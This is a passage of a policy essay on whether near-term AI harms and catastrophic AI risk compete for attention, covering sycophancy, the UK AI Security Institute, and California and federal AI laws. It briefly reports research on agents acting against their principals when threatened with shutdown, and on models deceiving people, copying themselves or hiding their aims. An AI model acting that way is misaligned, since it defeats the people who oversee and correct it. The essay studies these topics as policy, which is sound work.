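The two sides may also disagree about whose fault sycophancy is. A safety researcher can describe it as an error in the reward, but the suing states describe it as a way to increase engagement. Bristow and colleagues warn that "misalignment" can become a euphemism for such harms. The attorneys general asked companies to keep decisions about model safety separate from revenue, which a better reward model would not achieve.

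*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) makes a more ambitious claim. It proposes that sycophancy and "agentic misalignment", in which an AI agent acts against the people it works for, have the same origin: a model tries to please people in ordinary conditions but acts against them when it faces a threat to its existence. If this is true, research on flattery would be directly relevant to loss of control. So far the claim is an interpretation of earlier findings, which makes it a weak reason to move money from one problem to the other.

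### The general arguments for working on both

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the division into two camps was a mistake because the problems are connected. Methods and institutions developed for today's systems can become the basis for governing more powerful ones. OpenAI's new rule fits this argument, since a company that has learned to cancel a launch over a chatbot's personality may find it easier to cancel one over a more serious problem. Bristow and colleagues add that both sides seem to fear that design flaws built into AI now will be harder to remove later.

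This is a good argument for working on some near-term problems, but it favours those from which we can learn most about future AI. A welfare office may wrongly cut people's benefits using a simple statistical formula that has little in common with a language model. Fixing the formula would help those people at once but do almost nothing to prepare for superhuman machines. Someone who funds near-term work only as preparation for future AI would not fund it.

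Prunkl and Whittlestone object that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate distinctions, and separating them also helps describe sycophancy. The systems exist now and the effects are immediate. We know fairly well that chatbots flatter people, but much less about how often this causes serious illness. The harm ranges from bad advice about a poem to death. Someone who expects sycophancy to become catastrophic is making a further claim about capability and severity, which others can examine without arguing over whether the problem is "really" near-term. Clearer descriptions can settle some disputes, but they don't increase anyone's funding.

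In a 2021 paper on AI policy, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that the two groups could work together on selected policies while each kept its own view of what mattered most. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons.

The attorneys general's letter asks for safety tests before release, independent audits, public records of incidents and protection for employees who raise concerns. A parent worried about a teenager's chatbot and a researcher worried about extinction could both support all four.

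The two supporters would find it harder to agree once somebody had to carry out the policy, because they wanted the audit to test different things. An auditor with two weeks to examine a model might have to choose between testing how it talks to distressed children and testing whether it tries to escape human control. Their agreement still helps if the alternative is no audit at all, because an auditor who already has access can add a second test more easily than someone starting from nothing.

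Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further and argues that some near-term harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts two routes to such a catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, a very capable AI system causes a sudden disaster, for example by taking control. On the "accumulative" route, smaller harms such as manipulation, mass surveillance, weak security and economic disruption make one another worse. They gradually weaken the institutions that would help a society recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

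Chatbots that confirm millions of people's false beliefs could contribute to such a process by making it harder for citizens to agree on facts. If Kasirzadeh is right, work on manipulation today also addresses existential risk, so even a funder who cares only about human survival has a reason to pay for it.

The accumulative hypothesis is difficult to test, because one could connect almost any harm to an eventual collapse. A funder using it to set priorities would need to know which harms spread and reinforce one another. Harms that stay contained would come last, even if they were terrible for the victims. Someone wrongly refused a job would get help only if the refusal weakened society, which is a strange condition to put on redress. The argument therefore makes only some near-term problems part of the long-term agenda.

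### How rarely the two fields meet

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (the same Kasirzadeh) looked for shared problems in 3,555 papers, of which 1,775 came from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 from AI safety. The safety papers included preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The study highlights seven kinds of risk and five kinds of remedy that both fields work on. The table shows a selection:

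| Shared problem | Typical question in AI ethics | Typical question in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Can a person understand and challenge an automated decision? | What is happening inside the model, and can we control it? |
| Benchmarks | Does the test reveal unfair results? | Does the test reveal dangerous or unreliable behaviour? |
| Governance | Who is accountable for harm? | Is the system robust throughout its use? |
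| Learning human values | Whose values should the system follow? | How can it learn them from behaviour or feedback? |

Few researchers study both kinds of question together. The language model GPT-6 Luna scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously the paper engages with the other field's positions, and again on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high. Nineteen papers had no full text online, which left 3,536.

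| Type of paper | Engages with the other field | Combines their concerns | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

The 95.4% of papers in the first row are the main evidence against the view that the two fields readily cooperate, and the separation in co-authorship is further evidence against it. Three quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field.

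But a paper can help the other side without mentioning it. Sharma and colleagues don't mention a dispute with AI ethics, so their paper would probably count as disengaged, yet the attorneys general used it to defend chatbot users. The 72 papers in the second row also combine the two fields' concerns, so the 59 bridging papers are fewer than half of those that do. The study is therefore a better measure of whether researchers talk to each other than of whether their work is complementary.

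The number 59 is also uncertain. The researchers checked all 172 papers that the model first put in the three rare classes, but only 100 of the disengaged ones. Even if the model classified all of those correctly, as many as 3% of the disengaged papers, or about 100, could be in the wrong class. The researchers' scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the final agreement figure isn't an independent check. The collection ends in July 2025, less than three months after the GPT-4o update and before most of the lawsuits.

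When the two fields engage with each other, the subject is often values. About a quarter of the bridging papers and 37.5% of the confrontational ones discuss how to learn a reward from human preferences, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. Some of the confrontational papers express doubt that anyone can combine people's conflicting values into a single target. RLHF belongs to this area, so a problem like sycophancy could lead to cooperation or to another argument.

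The two agendas share little work on other subjects. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with adversarial robustness, which means keeping a system reliable when someone is trying to make it fail. Among disengaged papers, 20.2% do, and the same rate would give about 12 bridging papers. This is a missed opportunity, because a method that stops a terrorist from tricking a chatbot might also stop a 13-year-old, and the complaints against OpenAI allege that users can easily get round some of its guardrails.

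Safety researchers, in turn, almost never use participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help to design or judge it. Former users who have recovered from delusions could probably teach a laboratory things about flattery that it could not learn from a quiz.

Some safeguards work against each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalised groups, and a proof that making a system both private and robust is harder than achieving either alone. They recommend studying these conflicts systematically, including who suffers when one safeguard undermines another. In such cases the agendas conflict within a single project, and more money would not necessarily fix that.

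Projects that share a method can still compete for money. Suppose a funder has $1 million for interpretability, enough for only one of two teams. One wants to find out why a bank's model rejects certain borrowers, and the other wants to know whether an advanced model is hiding its aims. The teams will use similar tools and may learn from each other's results. But if the second team gets the money, the borrowers will wait longer for an explanation. How much longer depends on how much of that team's work carries over to the bank's model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study cannot settle this, because it deliberately sets aside cases in which the two fields' goals might be zero-sum.

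## The British AI summit and the AI Security Institute

In November 2023 the British government launched an AI Safety Institute to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Fifteen months later the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias, but kept loss of control among its subjects. This looks like the shift that critics of the extinction warnings had feared, but concern about catastrophe may not have caused it. Ministers also had national security and a new American administration to think about.

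### How the Bletchley Park summit left out bias and jobs

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park. Price notes that existential risk from AI had already come up in Downing Street by then. In its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government limited the summit mainly to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the time. Within that, it chose to concentrate on misuse, such as help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and on loss of control.

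The summit's organisers said they did not mean to play down the risks of misinformation, discrimination or mass automation. They thought existing international processes and each country's own policies could deal with these better. The OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 were already working on them, and the British government had a white paper on AI regulation. The summit was meant to complement this work without duplicating it.

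That is a sensible division of labour if the other forums have similar influence, but few of them could bring together ministers from the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies. Places were also scarce, with about 100 participants planned and roughly 150 in the end.

On the first day, participants split into groups to discuss four kinds of risk. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises what each group concluded:

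| Roundtable | Some of its conclusions |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Models such as GPT-4 make attacks slightly easier for less skilled people, and the risk will grow |
| Unpredictable advances | New models will probably keep surprising their makers, and nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after releasing it openly |
| Loss of control | Current models pose no existential risk, but there isn't enough evidence to rule it out for future ones |
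| Integration into society | Frontier AI threatens democracy, human rights and fairness, and tests of models should include effects on society |

The first three of the four roundtables concerned subjects tied to catastrophic risk, and only the last covered near-term harms. That group described its subject as "an existential threat to democracy", borrowing the vocabulary of people concerned with catastrophic risk.

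### The objections and the organisers' answer

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports that two campaign groups and the Trades Union Congress coordinated it. The signatories called the summit "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks, which they contrasted with being fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan. They also complained that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. This complaint is separate from the one about the summit's focus, since a summit devoted entirely to bias could still have left out the unions.

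Amnesty International (2023) warned against speculation about existential threats "at the expense of" people whose rights AI was already harming. Its researcher Damini Satija noted that Sunak had just promoted AI as a way to catch benefit fraudsters. In comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the summit's main outcomes "a step in the wrong direction". He said researchers had spent a decade developing solutions to the risks of existing systems, and he objected to the organisers' narrow definition of safety.

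Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, replied that it was about "next year's models" and that people overstated the contrast between short-term and long-term risks, according to Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit*. His reply addresses how soon the risks might arise, but most of the critics were objecting to the priority given to possible catastrophes over harms such as loans being refused today. That objection applies even if a catastrophe might happen next year.

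Clifford had better evidence when he and the senior official Emran Mian appeared before MPs on 8 November (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Government researchers had opened each risk roundtable with a presentation, and one, on bias, showed a model giving less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. Mian said that reports had "massively oversold" the split between groups interested in present harms and those interested in existential ones. But Clifford told the MPs that the summit had focused particularly on catastrophic risk, and that countries still disagreed about whether bias was a safety issue.

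Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published the pause letter that spring, told Bloomberg that the debate was "starting to melt away". He said people worried about losing control of AI had realised that they needed those who warned about immediate harms as allies in getting safety standards adopted. His account supports the view that the two agendas are complementary, though he has an interest in the alliance.

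The government would probably never have held the summit critics wanted, one of the same rank on bias and jobs. Without the alarm about frontier AI, it would hardly have called world leaders together, and the fourth roundtable would not have taken place either. More likely, the summit took officials' time away from near-term risks. Clifford said the technology department's AI staff had spent ten weeks "engaging with the world" before the summit. The same department was responsible for the white paper to which the organisers had referred bias and automation. If the white paper's progress slowed that autumn because of the summit, work on near-term risks suffered, but neither side produced evidence on this.

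### The institute's first remit

The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up earlier in 2023. Mian told MPs that it had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and that the government would keep funding at that level until the end of the decade.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for its early tests of AI models:

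- abilities that could help criminals or terrorists, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development
- effects on society, including psychological harm, manipulation, loss of privacy, biased outputs and discrimination
- how well a system's safeguards work
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving people or copying itself

One area therefore dealt mainly with near-term harms, and the first and third dealt with them in part. The institute also considered developing ways to check training data for bias. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead its work on societal impacts.

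Even this broad remit covered only the most advanced AI. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which helped to organise the letter, had complained that British public bodies were already making automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias. Many such systems are simpler than a chatbot, and the institute was not a regulator, so a person wrongly flagged for benefit fraud would probably have got little help from it in 2023, well before it was renamed.

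### The new name

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. It also quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". These statements are hard to reconcile, unless the institute had been doing little work on bias.

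The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the interior ministry on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. These images and fraud, which the announcement also mentioned, are near-term harms, so Kyle had dropped one near-term subject and expanded another.

Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, thought the institute also no longer seemed focused on AI "running amok". Kyle's speech that day, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, contradicts this. He said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how it could happen. He added that they were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", because they were not politicians.

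Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) answered part of this in a letter to the MP who chaired the Commons technology committee. He wrote that the technology department was addressing bias through other projects, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination. The summit's organisers had similarly said in 2023 that bias mattered but that others were handling it. Kyle gave no budget or staff numbers for the other projects, so the letter doesn't show whether they received any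 resources when the institute stopped working on bias.

### What caused the narrowing

The government's own explanation was national security. Kyle made the announcement at a security conference and said that AI's abilities relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. This emphasis predated the announcement. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had been on the advisory board since 2023, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security "from the start".

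This explains the new crime team better than it explains the sentence about bias, because a minister can add a team without announcing what the others will not do. The mention of freedom of speech is even stranger, because freedom of speech was not among the four areas the institute had planned to test. Kyle seems to have been reassuring someone who suspected that "AI safety" meant policing opinions.

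The most obvious explanation for the renaming is the new American administration. A few days earlier in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had said that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", as Axios (2025) reported. Britain then joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Meyer read the renaming as part of a strategy of aligning with President Trump, and Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) also describes British policy as aligning with American priorities. The evidence is mostly timing, since neither account includes a request from Washington or a minister's admission that this was the motive.

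Delays to a planned AI law add some support. The law would have made companies hand over their models to the institute for testing, partly to calm fears that AI could endanger humanity. Fear of an American backlash repeatedly delayed it, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. If so, the same pressure that probably removed a sentence about near-term risks from the institute's remit also held up a law meant partly to address long-term ones.

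There is much less evidence that people worried about extinction wanted bias removed from the institute's work. The government's announcements mention no such demand, and Kyle said in Munich that Britain rejected "the doomsayers". The institute's new name also dropped the word "safety", which is what people worried about extinction call their own research field.

People worried about runaway AI may still have influenced the result indirectly. Concern about catastrophic risks had helped to create the institute, and its priorities came to depend on severity. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, it considers whether a risk could cause "severe and widespread harm" or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it worse, and whether a government body is best placed to find solutions. A biological weapon will usually rank above a biased hiring tool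 on the first criterion. Loi and colleagues raise a similar objection to rules that rank every danger by its size. But security agencies were ranking threats by severity long before anyone worried about runaway AI, so the rule could have come from either group.

On this evidence, American politics and national security explain the narrowing better than pressure from long-term risk advocates does. Those advocates probably made bias easier to drop by helping to build an institution that never focused mainly on it.

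### The summits in Paris and Delhi

Clifford had told MPs that South Korea and France agreed to host the next two summits on the understanding that they would be about AI safety. France instead held an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, which produced a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that mentioned reducing digital divides. This focus was closer to the interests of the groups that had written to Sunak. The British government refused to sign the declaration, citing concerns about global governance and national security.

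Some people who worry about long-term risks were unhappy with the Paris summit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it a "missed opportunity", the phrase the civil society groups had used about Bletchley. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, defended the summits' original focus on extreme risks, arguing that it had complemented wider work at the United Nations, the OECD and elsewhere.

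The next summit, held in Delhi in February 2026, was called the India AI Impact Summit, again without "safety" in the title. A title is weak evidence of what delegates discussed, but the shift away from safety since Bletchley is fairly clear. Less time for catastrophic risks did not automatically mean more time for discrimination or lost jobs. Vance said he had come to Paris to talk about "AI opportunity", and Kyle presented the renamed institute as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". By then, both near-term and long-term risks were competing with economic growth for ministers' attention, and growth had more support in government than either.

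### What the institute has published

The institute still studies several near-term harms. Its May 2025 research agenda lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, "societal resilience" and "human influence". The last two cover much of what the original remit called societal impacts, but not discrimination.

The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists its blog posts from February 2024 to October 2026. Sorting them by title and summary gives a rough comparison of its output before and after the renaming:

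| Subject | Posts before the renaming | Posts after it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on users and voters, work, or society's resilience | 2 | 7 |
| Fraud, child abuse images and other crime | 0 | 3 |
| Bias or discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 23 | 62 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

The share of posts about society (the first row) rose from 8% to 10%, so this work did not collapse when the institute changed its name. These figures leave out two partnerships with companies that were only partly about society. No title or summary mentions bias in either period. The institute's first technical report, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities as well as safeguards, but none of the discrimination tests in the institute's remit. The demonstration about social class at Bletchley shows that its researchers had done some work on bias, and there may be more in papers or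 in the text of the posts. But what the institute gave up in February 2025 seems to have been mostly a promise to work on bias, rather than work it was already doing.

A count of posts doesn't measure staff or money, and the institute keeps some of its work secret. Its grants suggest that the larger sums go to alignment research, which is about making AI systems behave as intended. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most, for research on protecting infrastructure and systems such as healthcare and financial markets. By February 2026, an alignment programme had £27 million for its first 60 projects and later work, though outside partners contributed part of that.

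The institute has done more work on persuasion than on any other near-term subject. In December 2025 it published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots change people's minds, and covered the subject in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to a summary by the trade association techUK, larger models are more persuasive, and extra training can make them more persuasive still, but the same factors tend to make them less accurate. The report also includes the reassuring finding that when people look for political information in real life, chatbots may not increase belief in falsehoods any more than internet searches do.

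To study emotional reliance on AI, the AI Security Institute asked 2,028 people how often they used it for companionship, emotional support or social contact. It also examined a Reddit community for users of Character.AI's companion app, where negative posts rose sharply whenever the service went down and some users described symptoms of withdrawal. People who post about an outage are probably among the most attached, so the posts show that some users are dependent but not how common dependence is. In April 2026 the institute published research on sycophancy, which found that the way users phrase their input affects how much a model flatters them. It has also run a pilot study of how much AI helps people with common tasks at work.

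The AI Security Institute kept these subjects because they fit its priorities. More capable models are more persuasive, and a chatbot that harms young people may reach millions of them. When the institute explained why it had set up its societal resilience team, it cited chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm. The families suing OpenAI and the researchers worried about manipulation by superhuman AI could both use this work.

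The amount of displacement in this case therefore depends on what the government would have done instead. If the alternative was no institute, near-term risks gained research on persuasion, companionship and fraud that the government might never have funded, and the displacement rate was negative. If the alternative was an institute that kept its original remit, near-term risks lost some research on bias in advanced models, perhaps not much, and little else. The loss was large only if the alternative was an institute of the same size devoted to present harms, and no minister in either government appears to have proposed one.

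## American AI laws on near-term and long-term risks

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered both near-term and long-term risks. Companies training the most powerful models had to share safety test results with the government, and agencies had to address the risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Agencies also had to act on bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who had complained that month that talk of existential harms diverted "legislative attention" from existing ones, called the order "quite comprehensive".

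The order is evidence that a government alarmed about catastrophe can still act on bias, but it was an easy test because a president can add a section to an order without removing another, although agencies then have to find staff to carry it out. Congress can't add to its agenda as easily. Its members introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights, but introducing a bill takes almost none of Congress's time, and most bills go no further.

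President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The revocation and the later cuts to research grants set back work on both near-term and long-term risks. State laws are more informative, especially in California, where the legislature has passed bills on both kinds of risk.

### California's 2024 session

SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would also have required them to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

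In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading, but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

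The complaint about how people use a model resembles the AI ethics view that harm depends on context. That reasoning makes sense for a system that screens loan applicants, which does little damage until a bank relies on it. It is less convincing for the dangers SB 1047 was meant to address, because a model that can help design a weapon is dangerous even in an ordinary chat window.

Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with "over a dozen" bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) gives the total as 17 but lists 18:

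| Subject | Laws | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | 4 | Extend child pornography laws to AI-generated images, make it a crime to distribute realistic sexual fakes of someone, and make social media platforms remove them |
| Election deepfakes | 3 | Require labels on altered political advertisements and restrict deceptive content around elections |
| Voices and likenesses | 2 | Protect living performers and dead celebrities from unauthorised digital copies |
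| Transparency | 2 | Make developers describe their training data and help people identify AI-generated content |
| Health care | 2 | Make providers disclose AI-written messages to patients and stop insurers' software from replacing clinicians' decisions |
| Education | 2 | Consider AI literacy for the curriculum and study AI in schools |
| Privacy | 1 | Applies the state's privacy law to personal information stored in AI systems |
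| Definition | 1 | Defines "artificial intelligence" in state law |
| Government and infrastructure | 1 | Regulates the state's own use of AI and requires a study of threats to critical infrastructure |

Fourteen of the 18 AI bills signed by California's governor deal mainly with near-term harms. The last one comes closest to a law on catastrophic risk, since the threats to be studied include some that could cause mass casualties. In *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills Into Law*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff thought these laws would probably have a more lasting effect than the attention to SB 1047 suggested.

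If anything, the 2024 session fits the safety side's complaint that attention to near-term risks crowds out attention to long-term ones. Newsom had signed 18 other AI bills, so he could veto SB 1047 without seeming to do nothing about AI. But opposition from technology companies is a simpler explanation for the veto, and he might have vetoed the bill even without the others.

SB 1047 could also have helped efforts to address near-term risks. Newsom wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. Planning a prominent veto also gave him an extra reason to sign other AI bills. If that led him to sign even one he would otherwise have vetoed, SB 1047's failure helped the near-term agenda, but people outside his office could not easily tell whether it did.

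### SB 53 and SB 243

After the veto, a group of academics that Newsom had convened studied how to regulate frontier AI. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. The legislature passed it in a bipartisan vote, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Wiener's office. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which state senator Steve Padilla wrote in response to cases in which companion chatbots had harmed young people.

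| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Catastrophic harm from the most advanced models | Harm to people who use companion chatbots, especially children |
| What companies must do | Publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and respect protections for whistleblowers | Have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm, disclose that the chatbot is artificial, remind minors to take breaks and keep sexually explicit images from them |
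| Reports to the state | Critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | Self-harm procedures and numbers of crisis referrals, to the Department of Public Health |
| Enforcement | Civil penalties sought by the attorney general | Lawsuits by people the chatbot has harmed |

SB 53 and SB 243 had largely separate supporters. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that help write it and campaign for it. Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047. Encode, a youth-led group, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality, later sponsored SB 53. The latter group is an unusual ally for people worried about extinction, but SB 1047 and SB 53 both provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give more people the means to develop AI. The group's *Veto of Popular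 AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) described the issue as the accountability of big technology companies. SB 243 depended more on parents, such as Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

SB 53 and SB 243 therefore didn't compete much for campaigners, but both needed approval from the same Assembly committee on privacy and consumer protection and the same governor, and both got it. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) lists both among 16 laws on technology and online safety, of which only SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risk.

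Newsom vetoed two bills on near-term risks that autumn. AB 1064 would have stopped companies from offering children chatbots that posed certain risks, and SB 7 would have limited employers' use of AI to discipline and fire workers. If he was willing to impose only so many strict rules on the AI industry in one year, SB 53 may have made him less willing to sign these two. But he gave other reasons for the vetoes, such as that AB 1064 might end up barring children from chatbots altogether. SB 243, itself a near-term bill, is also more likely than SB 53 to have displaced AB 1064, because it let Newsom reject the stricter chatbot bill and still say that he had protected children.

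In 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on AI and the State Bar, which licenses California's lawyers, according to later news carried on his office's page *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). A count of that session's AI laws would include it, though it belongs to neither the near-term nor the long-term risk agenda. Illinois enacted that year's new law on frontier models.

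### What a count of laws can show

In both 2024 and 2025, California passed far more laws on near-term AI harms than on catastrophic risk. This rules out the crudest version of the distraction argument, in which lawmakers worried about extinction stop passing laws on anything else.

But counting laws gives a definition of "artificial intelligence" the same weight as SB 1047, which would have set up a new state board and regulated some of the world's richest companies. The count also includes AB 2839, one of the three election laws, which a court blocked, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. The total also depends on the source, since MultiState mentions a new law on automated phone calls with AI voices that isn't among the governor's 18.

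A count of signed laws also doesn't show which bills died in committee, passed in a weaker form or were never written. Displacement would be easiest to miss in these cases. For example, if a legislator's only technology adviser spent the spring of 2024 on SB 1047, a bill on biased hiring software might have become law with a loophole that the adviser would otherwise have caught, and it would still count as one law.

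Comparing states could help test the distraction argument. It would gain support if near-term bills became weaker or less common in California, New York and Illinois after frontier bills appeared there, but not in similar states without frontier bills. Similar states would be hard to find, though, because legislatures that take up frontier AI are probably more interested in every kind of AI law.

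### Federal laws that would override state ones

Advocates focused on near-term AI risks and those focused on long-term ones have worked together most closely to stop Congress from overriding, or pre-empting, state AI laws. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz championed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Its supporters included Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Marc Andreessen, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation*. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

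Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and more than 130 advocacy groups among the moratorium's opponents. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group focused on AI safety, helped organise the lawmakers and the advocacy groups. Its president, Brad Carson, thought the moratorium failed partly because it threatened many laws that voters cared about, including protections for children, artists and consumers. If he is right, the popularity of laws on near-term risks also helped protect state action on catastrophic risk.

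Shortly before the vote, Cruz had offered a compromise that might have divided these opponents. It included exemptions for child-safety laws and for Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops people from using AI to copy an artist's voice without permission, but none for laws on catastrophic risk. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that Cruz thought the compromise could have "passed easily" if Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had not backed out. She said there were problems with its wording. Since her objection was about whether the exemptions would work rather than the lack of protection for laws on extinction, better wording might have won her support and left the safety groups to oppose the ban alone.

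Republican leaders considered adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill a few months later, and a similar alliance formed. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* describes a letter from more than 250 organisations, including parents' groups, environmentalists and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The AFL-CIO (2025), a federation of 64 unions, wrote separately on behalf of nearly 15 million workers. In December a coalition of whistleblower groups sent a letter, published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), defending SB 53 for protecting employees who report catastrophic risks even when their company has broken no law. The coalition also complained that Congress had passed no comprehensive law on privacy, AI safety or child protection.

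Congress left pre-emption of state AI laws out of the defence bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and asked for a federal law that would override many of them but not those on child safety.

### A law on catastrophic risk that would have undone near-term ones

Most proposals for pre-emption before June 2026 offered little in return. That month two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft that offered more. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), AI developers with revenue above $500 million a year would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire licensed auditors to check their compliance twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. In exchange, the federal government would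 override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

The draft covered a balanced range of near-term and long-term topics, but it addressed near-term risks less forcefully. It would have funded AI education, set up a Labor Department research hub to study AI's effects on workers, and collected more data about layoffs. It would also have penalized people who use AI to commit certain financial crimes or impersonate federal officials, but the heaviest duties for AI companies concerned catastrophe.

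The draft's effect on state laws about near-term problems is the clearest case of possible displacement in American legislation. According to Trahan's office, the draft, which was mainly about catastrophic risk, would have suspended California's law on disclosing training data and part of the state's law on labelling AI-generated content. Both were among the 18 that Newsom signed in 2024.

Many safety advocates opposed this trade. Carson called pre-emption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but objected that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. More than 130 groups warned in a letter published by Check My Ads that pre-emption could block rules on how AI is used, even though it was supposed to cover only "development". Because most safety work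 happens during training, they argued, companies could claim that almost any rule about a chatbot's behaviour regulates development. Critics of AB 1064 had already complained that protecting children would force them to change how they trained their models.

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the draft for seven weeks and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act in July. It overrides state laws only on the catastrophic risks it regulates, and leaves states free to act on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, then backed the bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

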